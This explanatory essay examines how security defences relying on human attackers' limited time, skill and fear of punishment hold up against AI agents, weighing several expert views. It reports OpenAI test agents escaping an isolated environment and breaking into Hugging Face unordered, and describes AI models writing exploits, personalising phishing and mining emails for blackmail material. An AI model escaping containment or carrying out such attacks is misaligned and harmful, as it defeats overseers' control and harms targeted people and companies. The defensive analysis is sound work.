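# Security defences that rely on the limits of human attackers, and how they fare against AI

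## How defences came to rely on the limits of human attackers

A few computer security methods make an attack practically impossible. Most only make it slow, dull, expensive, dependent on rare skill, or dangerous for the attacker. These work because attackers have so far been people, with limited time and patience and usually something to lose. For example, a bank that locks an account after five wrong passwords assumes that few thieves will come back the next day for five more guesses, since the lock does not make the password itself any stronger. AI models can now carry out much of an attack themselves. They work fast, run in many copies at once, do not tire and may have nothing to lose, so defences that rely on human limits need reassessing.

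Defences came to rely on attackers' limits because nobody found a general way to secure systems without doing so. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial whose design principles universities still teach, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) pointed out that security is a negative requirement. The designer has to show that no unauthorised use can happen, which means having thought of every possible threat. No method for doing that existed for large systems. By then, testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems, and every time they found that users could write programs to reach information they were not authorised to see.

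### Work factor, friction and hard barriers

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for computers and borrowed another from analysts of physical security, which was to compare the work needed to get round a mechanism, called the work factor, with the resources of the likely attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. Such a password might be enough against someone who has to type each guess at a terminal, since trying them all would take 26 days without sleep if each guess took five seconds, but a computer that tries a million passwords a second would finish in under half a second.

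Friction is protection like this, which makes an attack slow, tedious or costly but not impossible. A hard barrier is protection that no amount of ordinary effort can overcome. A random 128-bit key, for example, has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine trying a trillion of them every second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. A missing permission is also a hard barrier, since a program without the right to read a payroll file will be refused however many times it tries.

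The distinction between hard barriers and friction is less clear in real products. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that many mechanisms have no work factor to calculate, because defeating them by systematic attack may be logically impossible. The attacker has to wait for the hardware to fail or search for a mistake in how the mechanism was built, and nobody can reliably predict how long that search will take. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on logically unbeatable mechanisms could create false confidence in the system as a whole. In practice, a hard barrier usually relies on friction too. Attackers can't guess the key, but the software that checks it probably contains errors, and intruders are kept out partly because finding those errors takes time and skill.

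An exploit is a working method or program that turns such an error into access or damage. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as running commands, over many steps. *The Attacker Has Left the Building* (2026), a manifesto about security after AI, says that agents differ from older automation because they can read their surroundings and replan when a step fails, which a fixed script cannot. Agents have already taken up the skilled part of the work. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, could turn flaws into the building blocks of exploits and join those into complete attacks.

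### When an attack pays

The work factor leaves out what attackers stand to gain and what happens to them if someone catches them. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, supplied both terms for thieves who break in from outside for money. The expected profit of a theft, in their model, is the chance of success times the loot, minus the chance of conviction times the fine, where "fine" stands for the money equivalent of any punishment. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, added the running costs. The average gain, counting the failed attempts, has to exceed the average cost, and that cost includes finding victims and turning access into cash as well as breaking in. Put together, an attack pays when

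*pG* > *c* + *qF*

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain, *c* the cost of the attempt, *q* the chance of being punished and *F* the loss if punished. This is the attack condition.

Suppose, using invented numbers and ignoring punishment, that an attack succeeds 1% of the time and brings in $5,000 when it does, so an average attempt yields $50. If an attempt costs $200 because a skilled person spends a few hours on it, the attacker loses $150 on average and would do better to do something else. If it costs $2, the attacker gains $48 on average and has every reason to repeat it. The defence is equally strong in both cases, stopping 99 attempts in 100. To break even, the attack must succeed 4% of the time at $200 an attempt, but only 0.04% of the time at $2.

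Punishment can, in theory, make up the difference. Suppose each $2 attempt carries a one in a thousand chance of a penalty that the attacker considers as bad as losing $50,000. That adds $50 to the expected cost and turns the $48 profit into a $2 loss. When attempts are cheap, nearly all the deterrence has to come from the expected penalty, *qF*, which is small if the attacker is hard to find or has little to lose.

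The condition describes one attempt, but an exploit can be used many times. Schechter and Smith calculated the value of a fresh zero-day to thieves who use it on one similar victim after another until somebody notices how they get in and the manufacturer issues a patch. If each use has a chance *d* of giving the flaw away, the exploit is worth (*pG* − *qF*) / *d*. With *d* at 10%, the thieves can expect ten uses, and a defender who doubles *d* halves the exploit's value without catching anyone. An organisation's own assets may be worth far less than the cost of finding a new flaw in its email software, but it can still be a target because the thieves will count what they can steal from everybody who runs that software.

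### The shortage of attackers

An attack can satisfy the condition and still never happen because nobody is free to carry it out. The number of attacks in a year cannot exceed the skilled hours available divided by the hours each target takes. This capacity limit is separate from cost, and for ordinary people it may have mattered more. When the Internet had about two billion users, Herley supposed for the sake of argument that there were two million attackers, roughly a third of the number of software developers. Users would outnumber them a thousand to one. If each attacker worked 2,000 hours a year, they could spend two hours on each user and would have no time left for companies or governments.

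Attackers with little time choose the targets likely to yield the most money. Herley argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) that wealth and fame are so concentrated that choosing targets this way excludes almost everyone, and that any attack requiring effort per person will reach only a tiny fraction of people.

Criminals used automation heavily to get round the labour shortage, in spam and in worms (programs that spread by themselves). Schechter and Smith listed three drawbacks. The program has to recognise what is worth stealing without a person's guidance, so it cannot take as much as possible from each victim. It relies on fixed assumptions about the defences, and where those are wrong it fails or exposes the attacker. Many break-ins within a short time are also hard to hide. Herley adds that most kinds of attack cannot be automated at all, because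 they need physical closeness to the victim, a long conversation, or research into the victim's life. Human attackers therefore had to choose between attacking carefully and attacking many people. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) write that defenders relied on this trade-off for over a decade, since scarce labour limited attackers to a few valuable targets or to generic attacks on everyone.

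Many everyday defences depend on one or another of these limits.

| Defence | How it protects | Human limit it assumes | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockouts and rate limits (caps on how many tries an account, address or device may make in a given time) | Guessing takes months instead of minutes | Attackers lose patience and have few addresses to spread their guesses over | Lowers *p*, raises *c* |
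| CAPTCHAs (puzzles that people should find easy and programs hard) | Programs cannot open accounts or submit forms in bulk | Only a person can solve the puzzle, and a person's time costs money | Raises *c* and the hours per target |
| Obscurity (an unpublished design, an unlisted address, software that only one firm runs) | Attackers must first work out how the system behaves | Nobody will study an odd system for weeks for a small reward | Raises *c* and the hours per target |
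| Patch windows (the time between the release of a fix and its installation) | Owners install the fix before anyone exploits the flaw it reveals | Working back from a fix to an exploit takes an expert's time | Lowers *p*, raises the hours per target |
| Alarms with human responders | Staff notice intruders and remove them before they reach anything valuable | Intruders move at about the speed of the staff | Lowers *p*, raises *q* |
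| Criminal law | Offenders risk prison, fines and the loss of the loot | Attackers are people whom police can find and who fear punishment | Raises *q* and *F* |
| Professional reputation | Employees and contractors who abuse their access lose their careers | Attackers have a name and a career | Raises *F* |

Nothing in the table is a hard barrier, and security engineers have always had reservations about some of it. Saltzer and Schroeder accepted that a code of ethics, or ignorance of computers, might protect information well enough in some settings, and they named contracts and barbed wire fences as other outside help. But they held that the mechanism itself should depend on the possession of keys or passwords and never on the attacker's ignorance, partly because nobody can keep a widely distributed system secret. They also had doubts about relying on detection. Someone who breaks into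 a flimsy file cabinet secured by an unbreakable padlock leaves visible damage, whereas a clever intruder on a computer can undo the damage and the record of it. *The Attacker Has Left the Building* adds that a defence that needs a person to notice, interpret and react becomes fragile once the attacker is much faster than the person.

### Why most careless people went unharmed

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2013) asked why such weak defences had not led to catastrophe, as they should have if security is only as strong as its weakest link. In one survey, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, and about 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Another report found that 80% of users were running versions of Flash, a browser add-on, without the latest security fixes. Yet by the estimates they cite, fewer than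 5% of users had an account hijacked in a given year.

Their explanation starts from the shortage of attackers. The weakest-link model assumes that each defender faces an attacker who will try everything, but there are too few attackers for each of two billion users to have one. The typical Internet criminal uses a single kind of attack against a huge number of people and depends on the total return. The expected profit is the sum of *pG* over everyone attacked, reduced by the chance that a bank or other provider blocks the fraud, minus the cost of the whole campaign. Each person's precautions lower that person's own *p*, so the criminal's profit depends on the combined effort of everyone attacked. If that effort is high enough, the campaign would lose money and nobody runs it, which protects careless people too.

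Even an easily guessed password can earn an attacker very little. Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1% of users choose their dog's name as their bank password, that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of users, and that it can discover the bank username for 1%. An attacker would then get into one account for every million people attacked. The trick is simple enough for others to think of, and if the account holds $100 and a hundred criminals try it, they all arrive at the same account and make an average of $1 each for investigating a million people. Attackers also gain little from reused passwords. If 1% of people use the same password at their bank and 1% have a bank username that a program can find, a thousand stolen Facebook passwords give a one in ten chance of getting into a single bank account.

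Car owners have similarly benefited from security they didn't pay for, because fear rather than cost deterred thieves. *Information Security Economics* cites a 1997 analysis by Ayres and Levitt of Lojack, an anti-theft system for cars. Once enough owners in a city had installed it, car theft fell sharply because the trade in stolen cars had become too risky.

The 1% figures in the argument about passwords are suppositions, and Florêncio and Herley did not measure what attacks cost. Part of the gap between carelessness and harm may also have little to do with the crowd of users. They suspect that banks catch a great deal of fraud after a password is stolen, and they take the very low prices of stolen credentials as a sign that cashing out is hard. The harm is still not small in absolute terms, since 5% of two billion people is 100 million. The model also leaves out people with a personal grudge,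 spies, and others who want one particular victim. But its central claim, that a weakness can be real and still not be worth exploiting, fits the attack condition and is hard to avoid if attackers have to make a profit.

People can safely neglect some defences only while it is expensive to target them individually. Florêncio and Herley explain that their criminal does not attack users one at a time because reaching one person individually costs far more than that person's share of a mass campaign. An attacker who can afford to study a single victim looks for the method with the best ratio of success to cost, which is the victim's weakest link. If attacks cost nothing, Herley argues, the profit constraint disappears and nobody can safely neglect any defence. He thought this would never quite happen, and called cost "the principal brake on attacker effort".

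The effort of tailoring an attack to one person protected the dog's owner. An AI agent reduces that effort by reading the person's public information and writing an attack to fit. It helps less with the other things an attack requires. In the bank frauds that Herley describes, thieves needed "money mules", people who accept a transfer that the bank can still reverse and send the money on in a form the bank can't reverse. Each mule could handle one or two transfers before the payments began to bounce.

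## Three views of what AI attackers change

Security specialists broadly agree that AI is reducing the effort many attacks take, but disagree about how much protection is lost as a result. Some think that defences that rely on attacks being laborious have lost much of their value. Others reply that AI speeds up familiar attacks but does not weaken the defences that stop them. A third group accepts that the old limits on attackers are disappearing, but expects defenders to compensate by adding independent layers of defence and exploiting weaknesses that AI attackers have and people do not. These views overlap, and several organisations make arguments for more than one.

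### Defences built on effort have lost much of their value

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report the following month, OpenAI advised other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or advances one step at a time. It also advised them not to count on attackers being as slow, as quick to give up or as short of resources as human teams have been.

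Part of the reasoning is that minor weaknesses can combine into a serious one. Suppose a server has a minor flaw, an account on it has slightly too many permissions, and someone has left an old password in a public file. Each may look tolerable by itself, but together they lead to the customer database. A human intruder might never have time to find all three and see how they connect. Agents can follow several routes at once, share what they learn and continue where another agent stopped. OpenAI therefore warns that they may find the one misconfiguration in an otherwise perfectly configured environment. Unrelated changes can also introduce mistakes into secure systems over days or weeks, and the owner can no longer count on noticing them before an attacker does.

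Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, makes the economic case in *Offense at Scale*. It argues that many security programmes are "implicitly calibrated to attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees is protected from expert intrusion more by the shortage of experts than by its own defences. Large companies benefit too, because few attackers can keep up an operation against a well-protected network, so defenders can plan for a limited number of serious attempts.

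Irregular argues that attacks need not become fully automatic for this to change. A break-in takes several steps, such as surveying the target, finding a flaw, writing the exploit and moving from one machine to the next. If one of those steps used to wait for a specialist, a model that can handle it makes the whole operation cheaper, even with a person in charge throughout. One of Irregular's test tasks requires the attacker to forge signatures for a service that uses an unusual digital signature scheme. The attacker has to work out the mathematics, find the flaw and write an efficient program to exploit it. Until recently, tasks of this kind separated real experts from the best models. A model's help with such tasks lowers *c* in the attack condition and eases the shortage of skilled hours.

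Irregular expects the people who review alerts to be overwhelmed first, because more attempted attacks produce more alerts and somebody has to examine each one. Attackers can also choose the weakest point, while defenders have to review every change and investigate every incident.

The most direct evidence that experts' time is becoming less scarce comes from Anthropic. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. The model also wrote exploits for Linux flaws, given only each flaw's public identifier and a reference to the relevant code change, which used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks per flaw. One exploit, which combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full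 control of the machine, took under a day and cost under $2,000.

The improvement was sudden. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the sandbox and other defences that surround this part of the real browser, so an attacker would have needed more than these exploits to take over somebody's computer. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless think models could end a fairly stable twenty-year period in which attacks kept much the same form as in 2006.

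Defences that depend on attackers losing interest look especially weak on this view. *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) advises companies to plan for attackers who can fail repeatedly, and to re-examine any protection that relies on obscurity or attackers' impatience. An unpublished internal address does little against software that can explore everything within reach. Slow approval procedures are also a weakness. Lorica writes that a company that needs three approvals and a meeting to cancel a stolen credential can understand the attack perfectly and still lose. He cites one recent intrusion in which AI helped attackers do an estimated two weeks of human work in under ten hours.

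The cryptographer Bruce Schneier extends the argument to any system of rules. He writes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, on Schneier on Security, that society's systems assume "more human paces of cognition". A tax code, for example, has flaws called loopholes, which accountants and lawyers exploit. A model that can search a large program for mistakes can presumably search a tax code too. Software makers can issue a fix within days, but a country usually needs years to amend its tax law, and lobbyists will press legislators to leave the loophole open. Schneier is confident that the big investment banks are already running such searches in secret, though he gives no evidence.

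None of these writers thinks that defence is hopeless. OpenAI says that fundamentals such as strong authentication, separating systems from one another, and giving each account only the permissions it needs "remain as vital as ever". Schneier expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, as do Carlini and colleagues, because defenders can use the same models to remove flaws before anyone else finds them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has fixed 271 flaws that it found with Mythos Preview. But Schneier and Carlini and colleagues worry about the years before defenders gain that advantage. Owners cannot patch many existing systems and neglect to patch many others, and Schneier thinks that finding and exploiting a flaw is easier than finding and fixing it.

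### What protects a system has hardly changed

Marcus Hutchins argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, September 2026) that most attacks have run at machine speed for decades. He is responding to security companies' warnings that AI now lets attackers move at "machine speed". Hutchins stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017 and spent over a decade analysing criminals' tools and infrastructure.

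His history begins in 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell student, released a worm that infected a tenth of the Internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 the number of machines infected with the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes it had reached almost every computer it could infect. WannaCry spread within and between networks through a flaw in a common file-sharing protocol, and reached somewhere between 3 and 16 million computers. It encrypted the files on only a couple of hundred thousand of them, because Hutchins triggered a switch in the code that turned the encryption off. Copies of the worm are still spreading. By his estimate, an empty web server connected to the Internet today will probably receive hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day.

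By the time police took it down in January 2021, Emotet, a network of hijacked computers, had infected 1.6 million systems without relying on software flaws. It copied each victim's mailbox and contact list and sent infected messages to those contacts in the victim's name. Later versions found conversations the victim had not yet answered and replied to them. Herley had argued that criminals could not automate attacks that need knowledge of the victim's life. Emotet got some of the benefit of that knowledge by stealing real conversations, years before criminals could use a language model to write convincing ones.

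Language models are also slow. Hutchins writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". Most criminals also don't want to experiment, and use whatever is cheap and good enough. They can already rent malicious software, spam, phishing campaigns, programmers and ready-made access to company networks from specialists, usually for less than building the same thing with AI would cost. If so, skill was never as scarce for buyers as the number of skilled people would suggest.

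People still carry out an important step in many attacks by hand, spreading from the first computer to the rest of the network. A ransomware gang that controls one office computer usually looks next for an administrator's credentials, so that it can encrypt the whole network and demand more money. Hutchins thinks a simple script could take over most networks from a single computer, and that gangs have not written one because they already succeed often enough without it. The security company CrowdStrike measures how long intruders take to get from their first foothold to another machine or a higher level of access. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. But the average was already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so Hutchins does not accept the trend as evidence about AI.

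Although he thinks that little has changed, his conclusion about human responders is harsh. If a company needs 30 minutes to cut off an intruder who needs 29 to succeed, it loses even if software reads the alarm instantly. In his account, alarms that depend on people to respond were failing before AI because companies used them as a substitute for secure networks. Irregular and Lorica could agree with nearly all of this.

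Hutchins also estimates the cost of AI attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses and no defenders, and the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. He calculates that each attempt cost between $2,500 and $12,500, or roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success, and says that a criminal could hire several people for that amount.

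This part of Hutchins's case depends on figures that were already out of date when he published it. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the institute tested a newer version of the model in May 2026, and it succeeded in 6 out of 10 attempts on the first network and 3 out of 10 on a second network that no model had beaten before. At the same price per attempt, a success on the first network would cost half as much, about $4,000 to $21,000. Working defences on a real network would presumably raise that cost again. Hutchins's other observation, that criminals have barely adopted AI, is based on his own view of their current operations, which could change quickly if prices fall.

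Hutchins recommends defences that work however fast an AI attacker is. When an administrator logs in to an office computer remotely, Windows may keep a scrambled form of the password in memory, and an intruder who copies it can often use it in place of the password. A company can set its software to disconnect a computer from the network as soon as someone tries this. It can also switch on a Windows feature that keeps these secrets in a separate protected area, leaving the intruder nothing useful to copy.

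*AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, by the security consultancy TrustedSec, makes the same argument. Its title refers to a video game cheat that lets players walk through walls. TrustedSec writes that "a blocked process is still blocked." A better prompt does not create a network route between two machines that have none. A hardware security key will not release a credential because a flawless fraudulent email has fooled an employee. TrustedSec also lists rate limits and lockouts among the controls that still work against machines.

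TrustedSec adds that the value of a flaw depends on whether an attacker can reach it. A flaw in software that anyone on the Internet can reach is dangerous immediately. If the same flaw is on an internal network, behind a login, in a configuration that almost nobody uses, the attacker first needs a password, a foothold and probably another flaw. AI may find the original flaw sooner without supplying the other things the attacker needs.

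TrustedSec's main example partly supports the other side. Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber told four agents to find a way for someone with no account to run code on a typical WordPress website, and not to stop when their first ideas failed. They succeeded, on software with half a billion installations that people had scrutinised for over twenty years. TrustedSec thinks they did so by continuing to look where nobody had bothered to, rather than by seeing something no human could have seen. It concedes that AI makes persistence easy, and that companies have a serious problem if their security depends on hidden detection rules, inconsistent enforcement and "an attacker eventually getting frustrated". It also says that almost nobody has a single clean barrier, and that most organisations have fifteen years of overlapping products and forgotten exceptions, with gaps between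 them that agents can easily search for. Much of the disagreement with OpenAI and Irregular is therefore about how much of a typical company's protection blocks attackers outright and how much only frustrates them.

*When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary from the attack-monitoring service SANS Internet Storm Center, argues that even the intrusion at Hugging Face fits this view. It holds that AI changes the economics of attacks but not how they fundamentally work. "The techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not." The agents combined exposed credentials with zero-days, a sequence that any defender would recognise. The remedies are also familiar, and include isolating whatever runs untrusted code and giving software accounts few permissions and credentials that expire quickly.

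SANS Internet Storm Center wrote before OpenAI published its full report, and two of its reasons for calm now look weaker. It advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone corroborated it, but OpenAI has since had two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assess the models' behaviour. It also noted that the strongest models solved only 10–20% of the tasks in tests such as ExploitGym, the set of exploitation problems that the agents were working on. OpenAI found that models had solved 700 of the 898 tasks, or 78%, at least once. The lower figure is for a single model in a test, while the 78% pools many attempts and includes a stronger model that OpenAI had not released, which is closer to the position of a well-equipped attacker who can keep trying.

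Policy analysts and practitioners have reached similar conclusions. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that AI has greatly changed the speed and cost of phishing, but not what the attacks look like. Goldfarb (2026) says in *AI Has Changed Attack Speed, Not Security Fundamentals* that shielding a flaw until a proper fix is ready still depends on layers of defence and sound application security.

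### Defenders can compensate

A layered defence requires an attacker to get past several defences in sequence. In December 2025 Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warned that this strategy could break down against attackers who adapt and operate at large scale, according to CSET's summary of his article (*Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity*, 2025). Five months later, after working through the mathematics, he was more hopeful. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) finds that a few more layers, or slightly better ones, can offset an exponential increase in the number of attempts.

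Lohn begins with a weakness of the automated attacks in Hutchins's history. Every copy of a worm tries the same trick, so against any one target the copies usually all fail or all succeed. AI could remove that weakness by making each attempt different. Lohn assumes that it does, and that attempts become independent, meaning that the failure of one is little evidence that the next will fail. In assuming this, he grants much of what OpenAI and Irregular fear.

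The defender still has an advantage because every attempt has to beat every layer, so each added layer multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs. Layers that only delay an intruder can also succeed. If each one gives the defender another chance to notice the intruder, the defender may be able to remove them before they get through the last layer. Lohn finds that this can work even against attackers who learn from each failure, if the defender has a reasonable chance of detecting each attempt.

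Greater speed does not necessarily favour the attacker either. Lohn notes that many parts of an attack are hard to speed up. Programs already scan networks automatically, attackers who send fraudulent emails have to wait for someone to open them, and encrypting a disk takes the same time whether a person or an AI gives the command. Defenders can also slow attacks deliberately by capping transfers, locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions. A tedious task holds up a person but hardly slows a machine, whereas an enforced ten-minute wait delays both equally unless the attacker finds a way round it.

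AI may help defenders use more layers of defence. Each extra control costs money, slows work or irritates staff, and a sensitive alarm produces many false alerts. If AI can investigate those alerts, a company can make its alarms sensitive to fainter signs of trouble. Despite its warnings about scarcity, Irregular also thinks that every layer reduces what an attacker gains from further effort.

All of this depends on the layers failing separately. Two products that rely on the same list of trusted programs, for example, may both let the same attack through. TrustedSec recommends that companies trace which control stopped each past attack, since a company with many products may find that one of them stopped nearly all the attacks. OpenAI wants overlapping, independent controls for prevention, detection and repair, and warns that agents may attack the controls themselves. Some systems also have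 few layers. Lohn's own example is a web service open to the Internet, where little may stand between a visitor and the flaw. He calls his models simplifications and offers them as a starting point for the debate.

Others favour detection. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), predicts that attacks by AI agents will be far harder to detect than earlier ones. It proposes "detection-in-depth", which means combining several new detection methods so that each covers gaps in the others. The arithmetic resembles Lohn's, but the layers detect intruders instead of blocking them.

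Advocates of deception want to exploit AI attackers' thoroughness. Defenders can plant false passwords and fake machines that no employee has reason to touch, so anyone who touches one reveals themselves as an intruder. Software that explores everything it can reach, which is what worries Lorica, will also reach the decoys. AI attackers are also unreliable. TrustedSec observes that a run may find the first flaw and miss the second, or waste effort on a configuration nobody uses, and that another operator can point the same model at the same code and find nothing. These failures cost the attacker money and, on a live network, may leave traces.

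### Where the views part

Eight questions separate these positions, and each concerns a different human limit or a possible replacement for it.

- What does it cost to attack one more target? Irregular expects expert attacks to reach companies that were once too small to bother with. Hutchins's figures suggest that hired people are still cheaper than AI, at least for taking over a whole network.
- Do rate limits and lockouts still work? TrustedSec and Lohn count on them. A cap on guesses applies to machines as well as people, but its value depends on whether the attacker can spread the guesses over many accounts and addresses, or avoid guessing altogether.
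- How scarce was skill? Anthropic's results suggest that AI is removing a real shortage. If criminals could already rent whatever they needed, as Hutchins says, the shortage may have protected fewer people than Irregular thinks.
- How often did attackers fail only because they gave up? The WordPress flaw survived for want of somebody persistent enough to find it. Nobody knows how many others have survived for the same reason, or how many of them an attacker could reach.
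- Do layers fail independently? Lohn's conclusion is encouraging if they do. A flaw or a stolen credential that opens several layers at once would undo much of the benefit.
- Does the threat of punishment still deter? An AI agent has no career or liberty to lose, though the person who launches it usually does. In the Hugging Face case nobody had ordered the attack, so there was no human attacker to frighten.
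- How long will the weaknesses of AI attackers last? They can be slow, expensive and unreliable, and they may be easy to trick. Carlini and colleagues see no reason to think that the models' hacking abilities have reached a plateau.
- Are mathematical barriers as hard as they look? OpenAI and TrustedSec both rely on strong authentication, which in turn relies on cryptography. Confidence in a cipher comes partly from the failure of skilled people to break it, and there have never been many such people.

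## The cost of attention: which targets become worth attacking

An AI model can now research a particular person and write to them for a few cents. If the rest of an attack were as cheap, the effort of tailoring an attack would no longer protect ordinary people and small organisations. Experiments leave little doubt that research and writing have become cheap, but they cover much less of the work of getting money from a victim.

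### Why scam emails are so crude

In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley asks why fraudsters who promise a share of an African fortune keep telling a story that most people find comical. He answers that sending the first email takes almost no work, but somebody has to keep up a conversation with everyone who replies. Anyone who replies but never pays wastes that work. Herley calls these people false positives, the technical term for false alarms. A ridiculous story stops most of them from replying, so the people who do reply are the most gullible.

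Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scammer writes to a million people, 100 of whom would eventually pay $1,000 each, and that each conversation costs $20 in labour. A believable email draws 10,000 replies, including 90 from people who would pay. The scammer collects $90,000 but spends $200,000 on conversations. A ridiculous email draws only 200 replies, but 50 are from people who would pay, so the scammer profits by $46,000.

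If a conversation costs ten cents instead, the believable email makes $89,000 and the ridiculous one just under $50,000. The believable email earns more whenever a conversation costs less than about $4. Switching to it raises the number of victims from 50 to 90, and the extra 40 are people whom the ridiculous email would have put off.

Herley also found that people were safer where potential victims were rare. If potential victims become ten times rarer, the number a scammer finds can fall a thousandfold, because the scammer has to be more selective to avoid losing money on false positives. The scammer needs to recognise good targets to make a profit, but can learn to recognise them only by finding many victims. Both problems ease when conversations take little effort, because a wrong guess wastes little and still teaches the scammer something.

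Gangs that run romance-baiting scams follow Herley's logic closely. In these scams, a supposed friend or lover spends weeks winning someone's trust, then steers them to a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers whom gangs had trafficked. In one Myanmar operation, 87% of the roughly 300 staff found and befriended victims. They asked early on about jobs, family and investments, and dropped anyone who had little money, seldom replied or kept expressing doubts.

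To test whether a model could do the befriending, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, without telling them that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. When the AI asked, 46% of volunteers did so, compared with 18% when the human asked. The sample is tiny, the two partners recommended different apps, and the humans were university staff with six hours of training, not practised fraudsters. Still, an AI that was almost as effective as a professional would be useful to a gang if it cost less.

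Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that, at the time of the interviews, trafficked labour still cost less than paying for a model. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages that a worker then pasted in. None described a fully automated scam.

### Personalised phishing for a few cents

Phishing emails try to get the reader to click a link or hand over a password, and spear phishing emails use details about the particular reader to do so. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent one of four kinds of email to each of 101 people, mainly from universities, who expected targeted marketing. Of those sent an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for an email by human experts, and also 54% for emails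 that an AI tool wrote after looking up each person online. Letting a person correct the AI's work raised the rate only to 56%. These percentages are rough because each group had only about 25 people.

The AI and human emails differed much more in cost than in click rate. Researching each target and writing the email took the researchers about 34 minutes by hand, while the tool did it for about four cents. They estimated that a click is worth about $3.20, assuming that 2.35% of clicks lead to a successful fraud and that each fraud brings in $136. At that rate, an expert who spends half an hour on each email would earn less than the average hourly wage in Russia, while the automated attack would be profitable. But the 2.35% comes from legitimate online marketing, and Heiding and colleagues point out that they left out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

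A much larger trial has since produced less dramatic results. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, targeted 7,741 employees of a German university. Given only an email address, their software read the first five search results, wrote a profile of the person and composed an email. It used open models on the researchers' own machines, as a criminal might to avoid an AI company's monitoring.

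| Email | Number sent | Clicked | Cost of tailoring each email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% | About 3 cents |
| Personalised by an expert | 100 | 24.2% | 7 minutes of work |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% | None |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% | None |

Here the expert was far better than the AI, but worked for 11 hours and 40 minutes to get 24 clicks, or about half an hour for each. The AI got 330 clicks on a budget of about $150, or 45 cents each. The expert would still be the better choice for a criminal who wants one particular person, but not for one who will accept any victim.

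Before the trial, the university warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which would have lowered the click rates, and set its spam filter to let the emails through, which would have raised them. The advantage of personalisation is probably smaller than the table suggests, because every personalised email went to someone with information online, whereas most of the generic ones went to people without any. In small comparison groups of people who did have information online, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on generic emails.

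Having little public information did not protect people much. Among those with the least, 12.7% clicked on the AI's personalised email, about twice the rate among those with the most. Czybik and colleagues found that the software followed its sources less closely when it had more information, so better models might use a detailed profile more effectively.

Accurate details about the target seem to make phishing more effective. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers simulated phishing emails with four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague's name and a shared project. The odds of a participant saying they would click rose by 28% with each extra level, roughly doubling from the lowest to the highest. Vague or mistaken details made participants suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake, and what people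 say they would click on may differ from what they click on at work.

### Finding what each victim would pay for

Cheap attention can also make a break-in more profitable once attackers are in. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) models the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the exploit. Because that cost is large and fixed, criminals attack popular software and do the same thing to every victim. They usually choose ransomware because nearly everyone wants their encrypted files back.

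A ransomware victim with good backups may refuse to pay to recover their files, but might pay a great deal to keep one of those files private. No criminal could afford to pay people to search a million mailboxes for such a file. Carlini and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the searching, using half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They gave a model each employee's messages and asked it to describe everyone the person was writing to. The model was given no hint of what to look for, but it identified a married trader who was having an affair with a colleague.

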